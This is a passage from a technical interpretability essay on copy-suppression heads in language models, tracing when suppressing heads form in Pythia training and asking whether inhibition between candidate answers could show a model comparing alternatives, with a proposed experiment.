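u(t) · u(t) = |u(t)|²

to the logit of t itself. This is always positive, so the model starts with a push towards repeating the current word, and negative heads might form to cancel it. In that case, early checkpoints should show these heads attending from each token to itself. L10H7 now responds to the predicted word and largely ignores the current one, but it could have started out differently.

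Tied embeddings can't fully explain negative heads, because McDougall and colleagues also found weaker ones in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, isn't necessary either, since EleutherAI trained the Pythia models without it. But the strongest negative heads McDougall's team found were in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's reproductions of GPT-2, all of which have tied embeddings.

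L10H7 suppresses function words weakly, which is compatible with all three theories. This weak suppression fits the third because function words have short unembedding vectors, which make |u(t)|² small.

### A stage of preferring the wrong name

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), which tracks how several Pythia models perform on the names task during training. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each model, from the untrained network to step 143,000. At each checkpoint they examined, Dahiya and Blondin measured how often the correct name had a higher logit than the repeated one (chance is 50%).

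In the 160-million-parameter model, this accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100%. The 410-million and 1-billion models had similar lows of 29.3% and 36.3%. Accuracy also fell below 50% in nine more training runs of the smallest model, which used different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

The 160-million-parameter model was improving overall during this stage, as its average loss on a fixed sample of text dropped steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Even at the low point, it was unlikely to output the repeated name, which had an average probability of 2.4%, compared with 1.2% for the correct name. Some other token ranked first on almost 99% of the prompts.

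Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the wrong preference to copying heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, they selected 21 of the 144 heads because removing any one of them helped the correct name. They then replaced the output of all 21 at the last position with averages from sentences that had no repeated name. On separate sentences, this raised the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's by 0.80. The same procedure raised it by 0.29 and 0.38 in the two larger models. As a control, they assembled 200 sets of heads that resembled the selected ones in where they attended and how strongly they wrote. These sets improved the difference by at most 0.06, compared with 1.09 for the selected heads on the same sentences.

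To check that the selected heads copy names, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information these heads read at the subject's first mention with information from a different name. The original name's logit fell by 2.03, and the substituted name's rose by 2.26.

The model might also have given an extra boost to any name that occurs twice. Let z₁₁ be a name's logit when it fills both subject positions, z₁₀ and z₀₁ its logit when it fills only the first or only the second, and z₀₀ its logit when it fills neither. An extra boost would make

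z₁₁ − z₁₀ − z₀₁ + z₀₀

positive, but in the 160-million model it was −1.05. Two mentions together add less to a name's logit than the sum of what each adds alone. Ordinary copying may therefore be enough to explain the early preference, since a name with two mentions can still get more support than a name with one.

### The head that later lowers the repeated name

To find out how the models recover, Dahiya and Blondin mean-ablated each head in the fully trained models and picked the one whose removal most reduced the correct name's lead. In all three models, this head attends from the last position to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. They then traced the same head back through training.

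When accuracy was lowest, these heads were almost inactive. L8H9, in the 160-million-parameter model, gave the second mention less than 1% of its attention. By step 3,000, as accuracy was recovering, that share had risen to 85%.

The researchers also moved each head's mature parameters into the model at its low point. They copied the weights that determine where the head attends and what it writes, and left the rest of the early model unchanged. The share of the gap in the correct name's lead that this closed is

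(lead with the mature head − lead at the low point) / (lead after training − lead at the low point)

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Attention to the second mention, low point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Attention to the second mention, after training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Correct name's lead, low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Correct name's lead, low point with mature head | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
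| Correct name's lead, after training | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Share of the gap closed | 35% | 68% | 41% |

Transplanting the mature head raised accuracy at the low point to between 69% and 89%, while transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11% of the gap. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 in the 160-million-parameter model raised accuracy only to 36%, so the early head wasn't just a weak version of the mature one. For the mature head to work in the early models, they must already have contained much of the information it needs.

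In the trained models, these heads lower the losing candidate, whereas L10H7 lowers the correct name. Removing L8H9 cuts the correct name's lead from 3.79 to 1.13, while removing L10H7 increases it. But at the low point, the repeated name is ahead, so the transplanted heads lower the leader. A head with the same weights can therefore lower either the leader or a rival, depending on the rest of the model.

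It isn't clear what directs these heads' attention. They may respond to the model's prediction, as copy suppression requires, or to the repetition itself, as L19H1 in GPT-2 Medium may do. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first feed-forward block with its output from a sentence where the second mention was a different name. L8H9's attention to that position fell from 0.93 to 0.68. But this change both removes the repetition and alters the information about which name is there, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

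The way the researchers chose the heads also limits the comparison with GPT-2 Small. They looked for the head whose removal does the most damage, so they would not have chosen a head like L10H7 even if these models had one.

### What the timing means for the theories

The naive-copying theory fits this sequence best. Copying heads already favoured the repeated name when the suppressing heads were almost inactive, and suppression became strong soon afterwards. We would expect this order if suppression corrects copying, but it is weak evidence because any helpful head that formed later would produce the same order.

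Tied embeddings can't explain suppressing heads in Pythia. Overconfidence on this task also seems unlikely to be the cause, since the model gave each name a probability of only a percent or two at the low point. But the heads could have formed because the model was overconfident on other passages in its training text.

Dahiya and Blondin did not test the three theories directly, and their study doesn't show why copying comes first. They suggest that suppression may become useful only once copying has made the repeated name a serious candidate, or that the training data may determine the order.

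They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of the sequences, all three symbols differed and the right answer was to repeat the last one. In the rest, the last symbol matched the first and the right answer was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance at some point in training. Training data with a common copying rule and rare exceptions is therefore enough to cause such a failure, though Pythia's may have another cause.

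In another experiment, an eight-layer model was trained on ordinary text mixed with sentences from the names task. When these sentences made up 5% or 15% of the text, accuracy dipped below chance and then recovered. At 30%, accuracy was already above chance at the first check after training began. A model can therefore learn the task without an early dip.

Dahiya and Blondin found a similar sequence in two of Stanford's GPT-2 models. In each, they again chose the head that most helped the correct name after training. At step 1,500, when both models favoured the repeated name, removing this head had almost no effect. After training, removing it reduced the correct name's lead by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other.

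They also tested a recall task in which the text gives the capitals of two countries and the model must then repeat the first capital. Accuracy fell from 57% to 8% before rising to 92%, and the head that later suppressed the competing capital had little effect during the dip. They found no such dip on a subject-verb agreement task.

### Roles that persist while heads change

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) had already tracked copy-suppression heads through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Across model sizes, name mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Copy-suppression heads emerged over a similar period, but their speed and strength varied more. Pythia trains on 2.1 million tokens per step, so 2 to 8 billion tokens corresponds to roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000, a range that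 includes the low points Dahiya and Blondin found.

Individual heads didn't always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed about the same. Tigges and colleagues tested the main steps of the names circuit at many checkpoints in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that the method remained stable while the heads carrying it out changed, so a suppressing role can outlast any one head that performs it.

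The copy-suppression heads in these circuits lower the wrong name's score, as in Dahiya and Blondin's study. Tigges and colleagues suggest that both names already have strong support when the heads act, and that the heads lower the score of the name mentioned more often.

An invented example shows how one rule could produce both this result and the opposite one in GPT-2 Small. Suppose a head divides its attention among the three name positions by a softmax over the names' current logits, then lowers each name's logit in proportion to the attention that name receives. If "Mary" and "John" have equal logits, "John" gets two thirds of the attention because it fills two positions, so the head lowers it more. If "Mary" leads by 2, it gets 79% of the attention, and the head lowers "Mary" more. The two names get equal attention when Mary's lead is about 0.7.

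This explanation fits GPT-2 Small, where the name movers have already put "Mary" ahead by the time the negative heads act. It fits L8H9 in Pythia-160M less well, because that head gives 93% of its attention to the second mention alone. In this example, the head would treat both mentions of "John" alike.

When Tigges and colleagues checked whether the method stayed stable, they counted only heads whose removal made performance worse. That would exclude heads that make the correct name less likely, so their results don't rule out such heads in Pythia. McDougall and colleagues did find some there.

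### Weaker heads in Llama-2

McDougall and colleagues examined two larger models, Llama-2 7B and 13B. On ordinary text, both have heads that suppress a predicted token that is already in the context. The clearest examples are L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B model, but their direct effects are much smaller than those of the strongest heads in smaller models.

On the names task, the heads' direct effects were smaller still, and the heads did not split clearly into those that raise the correct name and those that lower it. McDougall and colleagues conclude that these models solve the task differently, perhaps without attending directly to the correct name.

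They suggest that models with more heads spread each behaviour over more of them. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, while the two Llama-2 models have 1,024 and 1,600. If 20 heads each subtracted 0.1 from a token's logit, they would have the same combined effect as one head that subtracted 2, but none would stand out. The forbidden-word experiments on Llama-2 chat models also suggest this, since dozens of components shared the suppression.

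The Pythia results partly support this idea. Removing the single most helpful head reduces the correct name's lead by 70% in the 160-million-parameter model, 57% in the 410-million model and 49% in the 1-billion model. But these models have 144, 384 and 128 heads respectively, so the 1-billion model depends least on its strongest head despite having the fewest heads. Larger models may rely less on one head for reasons other than having more heads. Stronger self-repair could also produce this pattern.

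Besides being larger than GPT-2, Llama-2 has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Pythia does too, and its negative heads are also weaker, so some of the weakness in Llama-2 might come from its untied embeddings.

Larger models might also suppress copied tokens less, or suppress them with neurons instead of heads. One could test this by adding up the direct effects of all the heads and feed-forward blocks on a copied token, then removing all the components with negative effects at once. If suppression is spread over many heads, their combined effect should be large even though each contributes little.

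### Evidence from newer models

Recent studies have found heads that suppress specific answers in newer models, but mostly when something in the prompt rules the answer out. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines how negating a prompt changes the answers of Google's Gemma 3 models. In the 12-billion-parameter version, the researchers restored the outputs of five heads at the last position to their values without the negation. This shifted the balance between the original answer and the alternative back by 21.4% on the study's normalised scale, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%.

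For L31H13, one of the five heads, restoring only the part of its output that came from attending to the answer tokens made the original answer about 14% more probable and the alternative about 3% less probable. L31H13 therefore helps lower the probability of a word it attends to, as a copy-suppression head would. But the experiment changes the negation, not the strength of the model's prediction, so it doesn't show that the prediction controls the head.

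*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that attention in the middle layers mostly promotes the negated meaning and only weakly suppresses the original answer. When that answer is "Europe", the suppressed tokens include "europe" and "Europeans", much as L10H7 suppresses variants of a word.

Attention can also lower a word's logit without stopping the model from producing the word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measures direct effects on the logit of a word that the prompt forbids. On prompts that strongly favoured the forbidden word, attention in the last layer contributed −1.2 when the model avoided the word and −0.8 when it didn't. The feed-forward block in the same layer contributed +9.7 and +12.4, respectively, so it accounted for most of that layer's difference between success and failure.

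Most of the account of L10H7 remains untested in current models. The results on Gemma 3 show that certain heads help lower an answer's score, which is a much weaker finding. The experiments on false statements in Llama 3.1 8B and on letter counting in Qwen2.5-3B don't establish copy suppression. None of these results shows when the heads formed, which would require checkpoints from training. They also don't cover Claude, and researchers outside Anthropic can't run the same tests on it because its weights are not public.

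## Could suppression show that a model is comparing alternatives?

A search algorithm, such as the one in a chess engine, explores several courses of action and then chooses one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, list four parts it needs: a representation of states, a model of where each action leads, a rule for deciding what to explore next, and a value function for choosing a plan at the end. To compare alternatives, a model only has to represent at least two candidates at once, estimate how good each one is, and select the better one.

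Mutual inhibition would be a visible form of that last step, and the strongest version of the claim is that it would also reveal the other two. Two candidates can't inhibit each other unless both are active, and if a candidate's activity also reflects its worth, the better one wins. On this view, finding mutual inhibition between two possible answers in a language model would amount to finding a comparison.

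The argument is weak because it assumes that a candidate's activity reflects how good an answer it is. "Love" is highly active in "All's fair in love and", but only because it is already in the phrase. An invented prompt separates activity from worth better: "Anna wants the cheaper hotel. The Grand costs £90 and the Plaza costs £80. She books the". The answer is "Plaza", but it becomes "Grand" if the Grand's price drops to £70. This change makes the Grand the better choice without repeating its name or changing anything about the Plaza.

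### What the evidence would have to show

The model would first have to represent both hotels as possible answers in the same run, at the same position, before the suppressing component acts. An average over prompts can be misleading, because it shows support for both hotels even if the model supports only "Grand" in half of the prompts and only "Plaza" in the other half.

The model also has to use these representations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families on rhyming couplets. In all three families, a simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme from the model's state at the end of the first line. But when they altered that state, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. Finding both "Grand" and "Plaza" with a classifier would therefore not be enough to show that a model is comparing them.

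Next, the suppression of "Plaza" should increase when the Grand becomes cheaper, and this increase should help change the answer. The suppression could instead be a result of the choice, if the model lowers "Plaza" only after selecting "Grand". To rule this out, one can give the model the new price but hold the suppressing component at its old output. If the component helps change the answer, the model should then choose "Grand" less often in close cases.

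Finally, the experiment has to rule out simpler explanations. Each name should appear once, with the order varied, so that repetition and position don't favour one of them. Swapping the prices makes each name the right answer equally often, which controls for how common the names are. Effects should also be measured in logits instead of probabilities.

### Rival plans in a Sokoban network

Taufeeque and colleagues found inhibition between alternatives in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Unlike a transformer, it also keeps its internal state between moves, so alternative plans can affect each other many times.

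Each layer's state consists of 32 grids, called channels, whose squares match those of the puzzle. Many channels correspond to a direction. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Editing the box-movement channels changed the player's next move as intended 86.3% of the time.

The network plans by extending paths forwards from the box and backwards from the target until they meet. If two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, the channels for those directions inhibit each other. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

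This experiment measured inhibition between alternatives directly, because it cut only the connections between the two directions. Removing a whole attention head from GPT-2 Small also removes everything else the head does.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the strength of one plan in a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. They started the network with both routes partly planned. The network chose the longer route when each had two squares left to plan, but chose the shorter route when the longer one had three squares left and the shorter still had two. Changing one plan without changing the other was enough to reverse the choice, at least in this level.

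The result also shows that the plan with the stronger activity is not always the better one. Training penalised every step, so the shorter route was better in both cases. The network does compare plans, but it favours the one that reaches its target with the stronger activity. This is usually the shorter plan, because short plans take less time to complete, but in this level the comparison was not based on length.

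The inhibition appeared early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked it with

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction to itself and "cross" is the average weight from one direction to another. The measure rose from about −1 to +1 by 19 million training steps out of 2 billion. It equals +1 whenever a direction supports itself and inhibits the others, however weakly, so it gives the date of the pattern and not of its full strength. The weights continued to grow afterwards. The researchers also report the mechanism in four more networks trained from different random starts, although they describe the characteristic weights as present in "most" of the networks.

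Even in this network, inhibition can delay a move without ruling it out. Suppose one box has to go right from a square, and another box later has to go down from the same square. The short-term "right" channel inhibits the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term channel stores the later move. Once the first box has moved, the inhibition ends and the short-term "down" channel becomes active. Someone who looked only at the short-term channels might think the "down" move had been rejected.

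Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other architectures may learn different algorithms. An ordinary transformer, for one, lacks this network's loop.

### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero uses a network that is more like a language model. It is a transformer with 109 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Small, and it treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token. The full program also runs a separate search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network, which proposes a move in a single pass.

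They selected 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solves, each with one winning move. They then made a small change to each board that affected the best move, and copied the network's state at one square from the changed board into its run on the original. The square where the third move of the winning line ends, which is the player's next move after the opponent replies, was especially important. Copying the state at that square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any ordinary square averaged 0.55.

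Attention head L12H12 often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight between these two squares to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. The network therefore uses information about a later move to choose the current one.

Jenner and colleagues did not measure inhibition between moves, and they state that they did not test whether the network compares lines of play. Their puzzles also excluded positions in which two good moves compete. Log odds can't show whether the correct move lost support or a rival gained it.

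*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends this work and reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process information up to seven moves ahead. This is some evidence that the network holds alternatives at once, but it doesn't show that the sequences inhibit each other. The network could evaluate each sequence separately and add the result to the logit of that sequence's first move.

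A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines whether look-ahead fails on puzzles it calls "forgotten" or works normally but is overridden. Its subtitle states the conclusion: *Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. A network might therefore suppress a good move because of a habit from training, not because it compared that move with a better one.

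### Planned words and crowded workspaces

Language models sometimes prepare for a word before they reach it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that some models represent an upcoming word such as "accountant", which leads them to write "an" instead of "a", and that removing this representation changes the output. When writing rhyming couplets, the models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls it universal and finds it in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, whereas Ma and Rui found that only one of the models they tested relied on the rhyme information at the line break.

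A model can prepare for one word without representing an alternative. Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to comparing alternatives, because it can have two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", active at the end of a line that finishes with "grab it". If researchers suppress "rabbit" at that point, the model can write a line that leads to "habit" instead. Both words were therefore available, but because the researchers did the suppressing, we can at most infer from this experiment that one rhyme inhibits the other.

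*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines a wider range of concepts, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its method, the Jacobian lens, assigns each token a direction at every layer. The direction reflects how changing the model's state at that layer would affect the chance of producing the token, now or later, averaged over many texts. The paper argues that the concepts these directions represent function like a shared workspace that many parts of the model can read from, and it reports "some degree of competition" for access to that workspace.

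Some of its examples show several candidates at once. When the model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" along with nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43. In another example, the model had to decide whether to repeat its previous choice or switch. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the correct one appeared strongly in the lens. Any competition between them may have ended before the lens could show it, or they may not have competed at all.

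The evidence for competition comes partly from lists of 80 words. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read ranked among the lens's top 25 at any point. With words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 did, including some that the model hadn't reached yet. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals soon dropped out of the top 25. Words within a category stayed in the top 25 long after the model had read them, so the animals dropped out because of the new material and not just because more text had passed.

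But a word can drop in rank without its score falling. If "shark" has a score of 5 and ranks tenth, and thirty lower-ranked colour words then rise to 6, "shark" drops to fortieth with the same score. Rank has the same problem as softmax probability. To establish inhibition, the researchers would have to show that the colour words lowered the score of "shark" itself.

A second experiment blended the input vectors of two countries, such as 60% France and 40% China, and placed the blend in ordinary sentences. In early layers, the model's state shifted gradually as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, the state stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This experiment doesn't measure inhibition either, although the abrupt switch looks like winner-take-all. It reduces the state to a position on a line between the two countries,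 so moving towards France always means moving away from China. Adding more of France to the input also removes some of China.

Two components that don't affect each other could produce the same abrupt switch. If one becomes active when the blend is more than half France, and the other when it is more than half China, the state would change suddenly at the midpoint even with every connection between the two components cut.

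The study's interventions have a similar limitation. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight". When the researchers swapped the strengths of "fight" and "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned word affects the words before it, but the swap weakened "fight" and strengthened "light" at the same time, so it can't show how "fight" would have changed if the researchers had only strengthened "light".

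### What can imitate or hide a comparison

Support for a rival token can lower a candidate's logit even when no component compares the two. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 100 and gives "Plaza" a logit of 10. Adding a vector of length 30 that supports "Grand", at right angles to both the stream and Plaza's direction, increases the stream's length to about 104. The final normalisation then reduces Plaza's logit to about 9.6. A meaningless vector with the same length and at right angles to both would cause the same reduction. Entropy neurons could add to the effect if they respond to the model's confidence.

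Copy suppression can also look like a comparison. Both hotel names are in the prompt, so a copy-suppression head could suppress whichever one the model is about to repeat. If that name is the wrong answer, the head appears to have detected the better hotel. But more support for "Grand" should usually make such a head suppress "Plaza" less, as in the toy model.

Suppressing the current word can look like comparing alternatives when that word is also a candidate for the next one. After "The film was very", the next word might be "good" or a second "very". A neuron that detects "very" and lowers the logit of "very" gives "good" an advantage, but it would lower that logit even if "good" had no support at all. Neurons that lower the logits of common words could likewise seem to favour the better answer when that answer is the rarer word.

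A model can also compare alternatives without any component that suppresses the losing one. For example, a copying head might attend more to the cheaper hotel's name, in which case the attention softmax makes the comparison and the head increases both hotels' logits. Or separate components might each add evidence for one hotel, as in a race model without inhibition.

A single neuron could compare the prices directly. Suppose its input is the Grand's price minus the Plaza's, and when that difference is positive, it increases support for "Plaza" and reduces support for "Grand". It suppresses "Grand" because of a real comparison, but neither name's support affects the other's. Adding support for "Plaza" just before this neuron wouldn't change its output, so a test for mutual inhibition would miss the comparison.

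Writing out a comparison can also hide it. In the workspace study, removing the strongest lens directions hurt Claude's performance on a set of maths problems much more when it answered directly than when it wrote out its steps. The researchers think that writing reduces how much the model has to hold internally. If a model first writes that £80 is less than £90, it may have finished the comparison before it reaches the final "the", and the names may no longer be competing at that point.

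### An experiment on rival support

In the Sokoban network, researchers could cut the connections between two plans. In a language model, they could start by testing whether support for A increases the suppression of B, as suggested earlier. A full version of that test has five steps:

1. Write several hundred prompts like the one about the hotels, balancing the order of the names and the prices. Choose names that are single tokens and have dissimilar unembedding directions. Keep the prompts in which both names already have clear support before the last few layers.
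2. Use half of the prompts to find heads and neurons that lower the losing name, and keep the other half for the test.
3. Just before one of these components, add a vector to the residual stream at the last position. The vector should support A, here "Grand", without changing the support for B, "Plaza".
4. Measure how the component's direct effect on B changes, with the final normalisation held at its original value.
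5. Repeat the measurement with control vectors, and then with A and B exchanged.

If u(A) and u(B) are the two names' unembedding directions, a suitable vector is

a = u(A) − [u(A) · u(B) / |u(B)|²] u(B)

The subtraction makes a · u(B) zero, so adding a leaves B's logit-lens score unchanged before normalisation. Without the subtraction, adding u(A) would also raise B's score when the two words have similar directions. For example, if both directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding u(A) would raise B's score by 0.5. Adding a instead raises A's score by 0.75 and B's by zero.

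The result can then be expressed as the change in suppression for each unit of added support:

κ = (increase in B's suppression) / (increase in A's support)

Here, B's suppression means how far the component lowers B's logit relative to the average token's. One round of lateral inhibition with β = 0.5 gives a κ of 0.5. The toy copy-suppression head has a κ of −0.44, but only about −0.06 when the first token of the text gets most of the attention. The experiment therefore needs enough prompts to distinguish a small negative value from zero.

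One control would add random vectors of the same length, also at right angles to u(B), because lengthening the stream changes a component's input after normalisation. Another would add support for a word that can't be the answer, such as "piano". The researchers should also measure the component's effect on several other tokens, to see whether it lowers B in particular. To rule out copying, they could use a question whose candidates are not in the text, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, with "Mercury" and "Venus" as candidates.

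| Result when A gains support | Most likely explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| B's suppression rises more than with any control, and the reverse holds when A and B change places | The candidates inhibit each other through this component | Whether their support reflects how good each answer is |
| B's suppression rises about as much with random vectors, or many other tokens fall too | Normalisation or control of confidence | Whether a smaller, specific effect is also present |
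| B's suppression falls | The candidates compete for a copy-suppression head's attention | Whether the model compares them elsewhere |
| B's suppression doesn't change | The component doesn't respond to A's support at this point | Whether the comparison happened earlier or without suppression |

Adding an unembedding direction may not reproduce what the component normally responds to. L10H7, for example, also uses a second signal from the name movers. A second version of the experiment should therefore add the difference between the model's states when the Grand is cheap and when it is expensive, again without the part along u(B). This difference is more natural but harder to interpret, because it may also contain the information that the Plaza is now the wrong choice. The added vectors should be no larger than the differences between real prompts, since extreme changes can make a model behave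 abnormally.

If κ is positive, researchers would next test whether the inhibition affects the answer. They would strengthen A for the whole model but give the suppressing component the original stream, so that A's extra support can't make the component suppress B more. If the inhibition does affect the answer, the model should then choose B more often when A and B are close. This would be the nearest equivalent to cutting the weights between "down" and "right" in the Sokoban network.

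Researchers would also need to show that the support for an option depends on its worth. Lowering the Grand's price in the text should increase both the support for "Grand" and the suppression of "Plaza". If holding the support for "Grand" fixed prevents the extra suppression, the price must affect "Plaza" at least partly through the support for "Grand". If the suppression still increases, the component may be responding to the prices directly, in which case the model is comparing the hotels by some means other than mutual inhibition.

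Even positive results on all of these tests would not show that the model had searched through the consequences of each choice, because the prices are already in the text. A chess network would be better for testing this. Researchers could take positions with two strong moves, alter a square that matters only several moves after the first is played, and measure whether some component then lowers the second move's logit less. If it did, that would connect the inhibition to what the first move leads to.
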